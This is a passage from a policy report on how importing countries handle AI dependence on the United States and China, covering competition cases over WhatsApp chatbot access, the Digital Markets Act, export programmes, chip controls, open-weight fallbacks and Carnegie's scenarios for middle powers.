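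The size of the market affected the penalties much more than the legal reasoning. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so it took in the amount of Brazil's daily fine roughly every eight seconds. The Commission can fine a company up to 5% of its average daily revenue for each day it disobeys an order, which for Meta would be up to about $27 million a day. It can also impose a fine of up to 10% of annual revenue.

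Even so, Brazil gained from acting at the same time as others. Its tribunal cited the Italian order and the EU investigation to support its decision, and Meta had already shown in Italy that it could exempt one country. In December, Britain's CMA said it was prepared to impose its own interim measures to protect rival AI agents, as The News International's *Meta faces UK probe over access for rival AI agents on WhatsApp* (2026) reported. As with safety rules, a small importer can copy an order like this with little effort once larger importers have imposed it.

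### The Digital Markets Act

The EU also has the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which is meant to prevent such cases by setting standing rules for "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms many businesses need to reach their customers. The Commission doesn't have to prove that a gatekeeper has abused its position. It normally designates a company as a gatekeeper if the company has annual EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and its platform has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

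The EU's Digital Markets Act has no separate category for generative AI, but its rules can cover an AI feature that belongs to a search engine, an operating system or a virtual assistant. WhatsApp is designated under the Act as a messaging service and must connect with competing messaging apps on request. That duty applies to messages between people, which helps explain why the European Commission used ordinary competition law to protect chatbots.

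In January 2026 the Commission opened two proceedings to specify what the Act requires of Google in AI. The first concerns how developers of other AI services can use the same Android features as Gemini. For instance, a French assistant might need to respond to a spoken command or act inside other apps as easily as Gemini does. The second concerns Google's duty to share search data, including whether chatbot companies can have it.

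The Act covers cloud computing, but its thresholds suit consumer services better than business services, since a bank with millions of customers may count as one cloud user. In November 2025 the Commission therefore opened investigations into whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services even though they did not meet the thresholds. It also began examining whether the Act's existing duties suit cloud computing.

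A different EU law, the Data Act, already makes it easier to leave a cloud provider and will ban switching charges from January 2027. That should help a hospital keep a second supplier ready, though not much if it has built its software around features that only one cloud offers.

Other importers have begun to write similar rules. Japan's law on smartphone competition took full effect in December 2025 and applies to Apple and Google. In October 2025 Britain's CMA gave Google's search service a special status that lets the regulator impose rules on AI summaries in search results, though not yet on the Gemini assistant. American trade threats against digital rules also apply to these laws, so governments may hesitate to use their new powers.

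### Whether these laws protect local firms

American critics often describe foreign competition law as protectionism. Most of the companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers are American, but that is weak evidence of protectionism because importing countries have few technology giants of their own to regulate. A better test of whether a law is protectionist is which companies can use its remedies.

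By that test, the WhatsApp orders are not very protectionist. The services at risk in Italy included two American ones, Perplexity and Poke.com, and a Spanish one, Luzia, according to MLex's *Meta gets interim order in Italy to suspend AI chatbot policy* (2025). OpenAI and Microsoft also stood to lose access. Meta's complaint that the EU was helping OpenAI is hard to reconcile with the claim that the EU was helping only Europeans.

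The benefit to consumers is less certain than the benefit to these companies. Complaints from competitors prompted the EU case, and the authorities acted on a risk of harm before anyone could measure any effect on prices or quality. A user in Milan who lost access to ChatGPT on WhatsApp could still have downloaded the ChatGPT app. The main gains to consumers are convenience and more pressure on Meta to improve its own chatbot, while the cost may fall on the businesses that pay for WhatsApp.

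Importers have a legitimate local interest in open distribution. A São Paulo start-up that builds a tutoring service on a foreign model can compete for students if it has a fair way to reach them, even though it can't compete with the model's developer in training models. Hacker and colleagues' case for regulating deployers also depends on there being many deployers, which open distribution helps to maintain.

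### Whether competition makes models less safe

A developer that fears being overtaken has less reason to spend time on tests. Suppose two more months of testing would save a developer $400 million in expected losses, but being overtaken by a competitor during the delay would cost it $1 billion. If it has one competitor with a 20% chance of overtaking it, the delay costs $200 million on average, and the developer runs the tests. With four such competitors, all independent, the chance that at least one overtakes it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. The delay then costs about $590 million on average, so the developer skips the tests.

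Developers have admitted that competitors affect their standards. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

But fewer developers would not necessarily solve this. An American monopoly would still fear Chinese developers, and it could use its size to resist regulation. Competitors also have reason to find each other's faults. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results. A monopolist would have no competitor to do this.

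Competition can raise safety above the legal minimum, which is why some companies have conspired to prevent it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the agreement. Buyers of AI can encourage the same kind of competition only if they can compare models' safety and switch to a safer one, and they can do little about harms to other people.

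The danger of racing is therefore a better argument for making every developer run the same tests than for letting them merge. In the example above, a law that delayed all five developers equally would remove most of the risk of being overtaken. The danger of racing would also be a much stronger objection to a host country creating another frontier developer than to the remedies importers use, because opening WhatsApp or Android to more chatbots affects which companies reach customers and adds little to the number training frontier models.

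Open distribution creates a smaller safety problem. An order to admit every competitor to WhatsApp might leave Meta unable to refuse a chatbot with poor safeguards, which could then reach millions of people, including children. Regulators could let Meta exclude chatbots that fail published safety requirements, provided that Meta AI had to meet them too.

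## Industrial policy: keeping the lead, building at home or buying abroad

Competition law can keep a market open to rivals, but it doesn't create them. Industrial policy is a government's attempt to build up a chosen industry with public money, land, purchasing or diplomacy. The United States and China use it to stay ahead and win customers abroad. Importing countries use it to depend less on those two, but spending on building AI leaves them less money for using it.

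### How the two hosts support their companies

Private investors pay for most of the American build-out. Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, was meant to raise $500 billion of private capital, according to GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion*. The federal government helps mainly by making construction quicker and cheaper. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to offer federal land for them. A tax law from the same month lets companies deduct the full cost of new servers in the first year.

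Local consent for data centres may now be harder to get than money. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an American survey in which opposition to nearby data centres rose 12 points in four months, among supporters of both parties. County officials usually decide whether a company may build, although a president can shorten a federal review.

China has less money and fewer advanced chips, and its developers have won users abroad largely by giving models away. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four key open-weight releases from the first eight months of 2026, all of them Chinese. The government encouraged open-source development in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. If a company in Jakarta builds its product on Alibaba's Qwen, its engineers learn Qwen's tools and will find the next Qwen easiest to adopt. Some of these users later pay for hosted access or Chinese cloud services.

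Free model weights also hold down American prices. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model in September scored three points below the best closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. Much of the income from running these models goes to companies other than their developers, including American ones, so China gains influence from them faster than it gains revenue.

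### The American AI Exports Program

The United States wants foreign customers to buy American chips, models and applications together. Trump set up the American AI Exports Program for this purpose in July 2025. A later executive order replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents, so the programme now has "SI" in its name.

The Commerce Department named the first 33 groups of companies in November 2026. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, explains that each group had to offer hardware, data services, models, security and applications. American diplomats will present these packages to foreign governments as a "menu". The chosen groups get faster export-control reviews, help from US officials in talks with governments, and priority for federal finance. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply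 for support with a single deal without offering the whole set.

Companies had submitted 78 applications to the programme by July, three times what officials had expected, according to an IANS news report, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials warned that they lacked the staff to do the work.

The programme has little money compared with the industry it supports. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculates that the two likely federal lenders can provide about $305 billion over six years. That is roughly $51 billion a year, or 8% of what IFP expected the largest American cloud companies to invest in AI in 2026. The same money also has to pay for railways, mines and power stations. Federal finance would add little to a deal in Germany but could matter more in Egypt, where a loan guarantee might halve the buyer's interest rate.

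Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry that the government will use the programme to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. That possibility also makes the programme's success hard to measure. IFP cites a US trade agency's figure that every dollar it spent in 2024 generated $231 of exports, but that figure assumes the sales would not have happened without the agency.

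### Selling AI abroad while restricting it

On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department released its rule on remote access to chips, and the next day it named the 33 export groups. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) commits the United States to promoting American technology worldwide and preventing the misuse of sensitive technology. According to the press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Agencies rarely announce that others wrote their regulations, so the announcement suggests that the government was divided over the rule.

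The two policies conflict in some countries. IFP had advised the government to focus the export programme on countries where American and Chinese companies compete for influence, such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. Brazil and Indonesia are now among the five countries that need licences for advanced chips. Singapore, another of the five, had signed an American-led declaration on secure AI supply chains less than a year earlier. In August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

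Selling and restricting are easier to reconcile if the aim is to rent AI to foreigners without letting them own the equipment. The November rule already makes it easier for American cloud companies than for local firms to install chips in Brazil. IFP also prefers cloud services, because they bring in continuing revenue, make it harder for Chinese competitors to enter, and let the provider "revoke access if necessary".

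That last feature gives a buyer that remembers the June shutdown a reason to refuse. IFP accepts that most countries want American technology without depending on America, and that Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have good reasons to deal with both hosts. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes America's chance to shape how AI spreads as narrow and probably shrinking. Restrictions therefore do the most damage now, while many countries are still choosing suppliers.

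Wealthy partners can still negotiate exceptions. In November the United States agreed to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

### What importers can choose from

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies: specialise in part of the supply chain, align with the United States or China, share resources with other countries, or hedge by combining several suppliers. A country can also train its own models, run other people's models on its own computers, or concentrate on using AI well. Most governments do several of these at once. The costs below are rough, and those for training and running models come mainly from Woodward and Rogoyski.

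| Option | Rough cost | What it secures | What stays dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt an open-weight model | Under $10 million per model | Local languages and specialist uses | The original model and the chips |
| Train a frontier model alone | $1–3 billion per model by late 2027, plus the computers | A model that no host can withdraw | Chips, and the money for each successor |
| Run models on domestic computers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Service during a cut-off | New chips and newer models |
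| Share a frontier programme | Perhaps $500 billion over four years | Joint control of a leading model | Chips and the partners' agreement |
| Hold part of the supply chain | Often billions, over decades | Bargaining power | The frontier models themselves |
| Align with one host | Investment and political concessions | Better access while relations are good | Almost everything |
| Adopt quickly | Training, new software and reorganised work | Higher productivity | Whoever supplies the model |

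### Training a national model

A country that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay again for every new generation of models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, a government that spends $300 million this year needs about $1.05 billion next year and $3.7 billion the year after to keep its position. Better algorithms make last year's performance much cheaper to reproduce, but the leaders benefit from them too.

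Most countries therefore take an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen and train it further on local text, which costs a few million dollars. A Chilean ministry could train such a model on its own forms and legal terms without paying to develop the general abilities the model already has.

India has put more weight on using AI than on matching the most advanced models. In 2024 its government approved about $1.25 billion over five years for AI, including subsidised chips for start-ups and universities. The Indian company Sarvam trains models on Indian languages for use in health and education. Even this programme relies on foreign chips and capital, including financing from the United Arab Emirates for a supercomputer.

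Japan's government promised far more in 2024, pledging over ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) for chips and AI by fiscal 2030. Woodward and Rogoyski describe its domestic models as a selective fallback, since Japan still expects to use American models for much of its work. The United Arab Emirates produced the Falcon family of open-weight models but still relies on American chips.

Woodward and Rogoyski report that about 70% of the "national" projects in the CNAS index have at least one foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners are American. Foreign partners can bring skills and money that a country lacks, but a government that pays extra for independence should check whether its American partner could still stop the service.

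National products have a better chance where the global market leaves a need unmet. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Frontier developers have little commercial reason to do this. The example also fits Stanford HAI's finding that countries have more room to specialise in applications than in models or computing power.

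### Running models on domestic computers

A government can control where a model runs without having trained it. It can install an open-weight model, or a closed one under licence, in a data centre subject only to local law. Woodward and Rogoyski call this "inference sovereignty", because inference is the work a model does when it answers a request.

A small government office could run Kimi K3 on two ordinary eight-chip servers, which together cost well under $1 million. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes if compressed to half a byte each. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so storing the model takes ten chips, and two servers leave some memory for running it. A national health service would need many more copies of the model, along with spare machines and engineers on call at night.

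The EU is building on a much larger scale, partly so that Europeans can train models as well as run them. Its InvestAI programme aims to mobilise €200 billion and to support four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Together they would have up to 500,000 chips, fewer than the roughly 550,000 in SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone.

Europe's high electricity prices are a smaller obstacle to building AI clusters than getting enough chips and connecting them to the grid before they are out of date. Electricity costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States. A cluster of 100,000 chips draws around 150 megawatts, or 1.3 million megawatt-hours a year. If power costs $80 per megawatt-hour in Texas and $160 in Germany, running the cluster in Germany would cost about $105 million more a year, while the cluster itself costs $3 billion to $5 billion.

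Saudi Arabia plans to spend over $100 billion through HUMAIN, and the Emirates plan a five-gigawatt campus with more than twice HUMAIN's target capacity. These data centres would give both countries more computing power but only limited independence, because both accepted American conditions to get the chips.

Owning the computers gives a government time to negotiate if the United States stops selling it chips, but repairs would become harder and the installed chips would be slower than newer ones elsewhere.

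A government also needs a use for the computing capacity it builds. IFP recommends smaller projects where demand is uncertain, citing a one-gigawatt data centre that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled. Kenya's geothermal power makes it a good site, but chips lose value every month they sit idle.

### Sharing the cost of a frontier model

Several countries could train one model together and then each run its own copy. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing it. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so that cost is worth sharing. If ten countries split a $3 billion training programme equally, each pays $300 million and can still decide which ministries use the model and under whose law.

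Germany's Jupiter supercomputer already has 24,000 AI chips. By a rough calculation, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months running at 40% of their top speed, if scientists gave up the whole machine for that time. The gigafactories would be much faster.

The OECD article also cites talent as an argument for the idea, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left for Silicon Valley long ago. Persuading them to return would take high salaries and a large number of chips.

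Staying at the frontier would cost much more than building one model. Leicht has estimated that it would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, or roughly 0.6% of the combined GDP of the G7 countries other than the United States, which is about $21 trillion. These countries could afford it, but the largest American cloud companies invest several times as much, and finance ministries would be risking taxpayers' money on a project that might come second.

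Supporters cite the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as proof that countries can carry out large technical projects together. The fusion project ITER, which the OECD article also mentions, is a warning. Its members have spread the manufacturing among themselves, and the start of its experiments has slipped from 2025 to 2034. A nine-year delay would leave an AI project too far behind to compete. The members of a shared AI project would have to agree quickly on where to put the chips, who gets the model first and whether it is safe to release. They would also need American chips unless they could replace those too.

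A smaller group may work better than a large one. Chatham House suggests, for example, that Nordic countries could share data centres in their cool climate. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can't match either host alone but can preserve a meaningful choice by acting together. Buying jointly and sharing computers would give them some of that choice, at much lower risk than racing for the frontier.

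### Holding a necessary part of the supply chain

A country with no frontier model may still make something that frontier developers depend on. This is often called a chokepoint, because whoever controls it can cut others off. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht thinks finding a chokepoint is the most promising path for these countries. Leicht includes bottlenecks between AI progress and its real-world effects, so leading in factory robots might count, as well as making lithography machines.

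Chokepoints take a long time to create. ASML spent more than €6 billion over 17 years developing its most advanced lithography, and TSMC has been making other companies' chips since 1987. Keeping a chokepoint can be expensive too. In 2024 a Japanese state-backed fund bought JSR, which makes light-sensitive coatings for chip production, for about $6 billion. Chatham House recommends that governments audit their supply chains, choose one or two strengths to invest in, and screen foreign takeovers of important companies. It regards Google's purchase of DeepMind as a major strategic loss for Britain.

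Threatening to withhold a good can win concessions. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on rare-earth minerals, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks, China and the United States agreed to a truce in which China suspended those controls and the United States suspended a rule extending export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

The Netherlands would have more trouble doing the same, partly because ASML's machines contain American parts. A Dutch government would do better to bargain with a promise of reliable supply and servicing, and save any threat for an emergency.

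### Aligning with one host

Aligning with a country that leads in AI is quicker than building a domestic industry. Chatham House's main example is the United Arab Emirates, which gave up hopes of full technological independence in exchange for American chips, models and data-centre investment. It could bargain over the terms because it had capital and energy to offer. Chatham House advises other countries to get access guarantees in writing and to keep the technical staff they would need to end the arrangement if its terms get worse.

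Forethought, a research organisation, makes the more ambitious argument that if the United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China, Britain, Japan and others can insist on lasting access to frontier AI in return. Such a deal would be hard to enforce, and Forethought itself asks what Britain could realistically do if the United States took the help and then refused access.

The June shutdown hit close allies along with everyone else, so an alliance alone is weak protection. Aligning with Washington also closes off China as an alternative. A country that removes Chinese equipment loses a supplier it might have used in the next crisis, so it should negotiate valuable concessions before agreeing.

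Hedging keeps that supplier available. Japan combines American cloud services and frontier models with domestic firms and Japanese-language models, an approach Chatham House thinks suits technically skilled countries such as Japan and Singapore. Hedging costs more to run because engineers have to make different suppliers' systems work together, and it can make each supplier's government suspicious. Singapore's place on the November licence list shows how a country that does business with both sides can lose some access to one.

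### Adopting quickly

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The version published by the Foundation for American Innovation stresses that these countries already have working institutions to transform. For example, a Danish tax office with good records can get more from a rented model than a tax office with paper files in the country that has the best model.

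This option has drawbacks that don't appear in an AI budget. Hospitals have to reorganise their work and retrain staff while still treating patients, and some people lose their jobs. Faster adoption also makes it more damaging if access is later cut off. Leicht and Ball recognise this risk, since one of the first questions they want governments to answer is how to arrange access through contracts, technology and institutions.

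### Open-weight models as a fallback

How much a country loses if its access to a model is cut off depends on how good its second choice is. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla, citing Epoch AI's index, puts the average gap at about four months. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

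| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on general benchmarks | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo on general benchmarks | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, cited by Mozilla in September 2026 | Average gap on a general index | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

These gaps are short enough to make open-weight models a serious fallback for office work, translation and most programming. They matter more to a cyber agency, because its opponent may be using the best model available. The general comparisons also leave out models that developers share only with selected partners, so the real frontier may be further ahead.

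A gap in months can be turned into a gap in ability. METR measures how long a task would take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla's analysis of METR's data suggests that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and that open models are 4.4 months behind. The ratio between them is therefore

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If an open model can complete a seven-hour task, the best closed model can complete one of about twelve hours. Many jobs include no tasks as long as seven hours, and for those, falling back on an open model works nearly as well.

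The fallback gets worse if new open models stop coming. If a government stores today's best open model and gets no update for a year, while closed models keep improving at the same rate, the gap grows to 16.4 months and the ratio to about 8. The stored copy can still sort medical records as well as before, but it would be a poor defence against a new model that attackers had stolen or rented.

China could stop the updates. Beijing's October draft leaves existing public weights alone but is less clear about new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that officials might change course if, for example, criminals used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. Companies might also stop releasing the weights of their best models once they had enough paying customers. Importers would then fall back on Ergo and, on Raschka's figures, lose about 84 more days. That loss is tolerable, but importers would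 then rely on American companies for both their first choice and their reserve.

The United States has considered restricting American access to Chinese model weights. After reports in July 2026 that Washington might do so, the Little Tech Association wrote to officials on behalf of 179 founders and companies. It proposed stricter rules for models that a foreign adversary still controls or operates, but not for public weights that an American company runs on its own machines. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for the opposite that same week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

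Mozilla reported that by September Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. Mozilla was not a neutral observer, since it had signed the companies' joint statement. A future administration could also reopen the question. An American ban wouldn't affect copies already abroad, but it could stop American cloud providers from running the model and American websites from distributing it. Many foreign users now get the model through these services.

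A government may find it hard to rule out hidden faults in an open-weight model trained abroad, though testing helps. Users can also remove the safeguards from these models, but that is a weaker reason to avoid them, because criminals can download the same files whether or not a hospital does.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

The right mix of these options depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) builds four scenarios from the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", its term for the advantage of the best models over open-weight or other cheap alternatives.

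The "Chokepoint World" scenario combines fast progress with a large premium. A few companies use huge amounts of computing power and prevent rivals from distilling their models, so nobody else can copy their systems. The United States then has the means and the motive to restrict access. The other three scenarios are "Tiered Access" (slow progress, large premium), "Transform or Die" (fast progress, small premium) and "Adopt for Advantage" (slow progress, small premium).

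Carnegie's researchers note that the two variables are linked, and the formula above shows one reason. The premium can grow even when followers fall no further behind in time. If open models stay 4.4 months behind but abilities double every two months instead of every 5.5, the ratio rises from 1.74 to about 4.6.

Japan has something to gain from nearly every option, so it shows well how the best policy changes.

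| Scenario | Speed | Frontier premium | Japan's best use of its next billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Strengthen its chip suppliers and trade reliable supply for access |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Qualify for the top tier, and consider a shared frontier model |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Reorganise work, retrain people and strengthen cyber defence |
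| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Adapt cheap models for robots, factories and care homes |

In Chokepoint World, Japan's influence in Washington would come from its chip suppliers, not from a national model, which would be far behind. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat silicon wafers for the most advanced lithography, and Japanese companies make most of the coating. The Japanese government should keep these companies in Japanese hands, fund the research that keeps them ahead, and ask for a written promise of access before an emergency arises.

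If progress is slow but the premium stays large, American officials can sort customers into tiers without worrying much that the tiers will soon be outdated. Japan would want to meet the security conditions for the top tier. A shared frontier model also makes more sense in this scenario than in any other, because the frontier would be advancing more slowly and the partners would gain a lot by reaching it.

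If progress is fast and the premium is small, Japanese companies could get powerful models from many suppliers, and so could their competitors in South Korea and Germany. Leverage over chips would then get Japan little that it couldn't already get on the market. Japan's shrinking workforce gives it a strong reason to automate, but its companies would have to change how they work within a few years. Attackers would have equally good models, so the government would also need to repair old computer systems quickly.

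Slow progress and a small premium would be the easiest case. Japan could let hospitals and factories experiment, copy what worked and sell the resulting products abroad. It would have little reason to pay for a frontier model or to make large concessions to Washington.

In late 2026, AI progress seems fast, and the advantage of using the best model seems to depend on the task. A Japanese insurer that uses AI to answer letters could switch to Kimi K3.1 Pro with little loss, but a gap of six or seven months would matter to Japan's cyber-defence agency. The government can therefore treat most of the economy as if it were in the Transform or Die scenario, while negotiating as if its security services were in the Chokepoint World scenario.

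Carnegie's researchers recommend chokepoints in almost every scenario because chokepoints matter most when the danger is greatest. That advice suits Japan, which already has several, but Kenya has none in the chip industry and can't create one in time. Kenya would do better to keep copies of open models, negotiate jointly with other countries, and spend most of its money on using AI.

### Sovereignty as insurance or as a distraction

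Supporters of sovereign AI can reasonably compare it to insurance. An emergency grain store is useful even if shops normally sell better grain. Similarly, if a foreign order stops the model that a country uses to pay benefits or detect attacks on its power grid, a weaker domestic system is worth far more than none. For a country with a $500 billion economy, a system costing $200 million a year would take 0.04% of output. It would be useful even if nobody cut off access to foreign models, because the countries hosting them would gain less by threatening a country that can manage without them. It would also train engineers who could judge foreign models before ministries bought them.

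Critics answer that most sovereign programmes buy prestige. Suppose a country with a $1 trillion economy spends $3 billion on a model that is a year behind the frontier when it is released. If the same money and engineers could have brought a 0.5% productivity gain forward by a year, the country has given up $5 billion of output for a product that few people want. It loses more if ministers then try to justify the expense by making schools and hospitals use the model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the Tony Blair Institute's conclusion that countries will fall behind mainly because they fail to use the AI available to them.

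The critics are right to object to most countries' attempts to train a competitive model alone. The costs rise every year, the resulting model still runs on foreign chips, and a free, downloadable model may be better. Their objections are much weaker against running open models on domestic computers, which costs far less and protects a country's most essential services. Domestic computers can also speed up adoption. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records abroad can use a model in a local data centre now, instead of waiting years for a legal agreement with a foreign provider.
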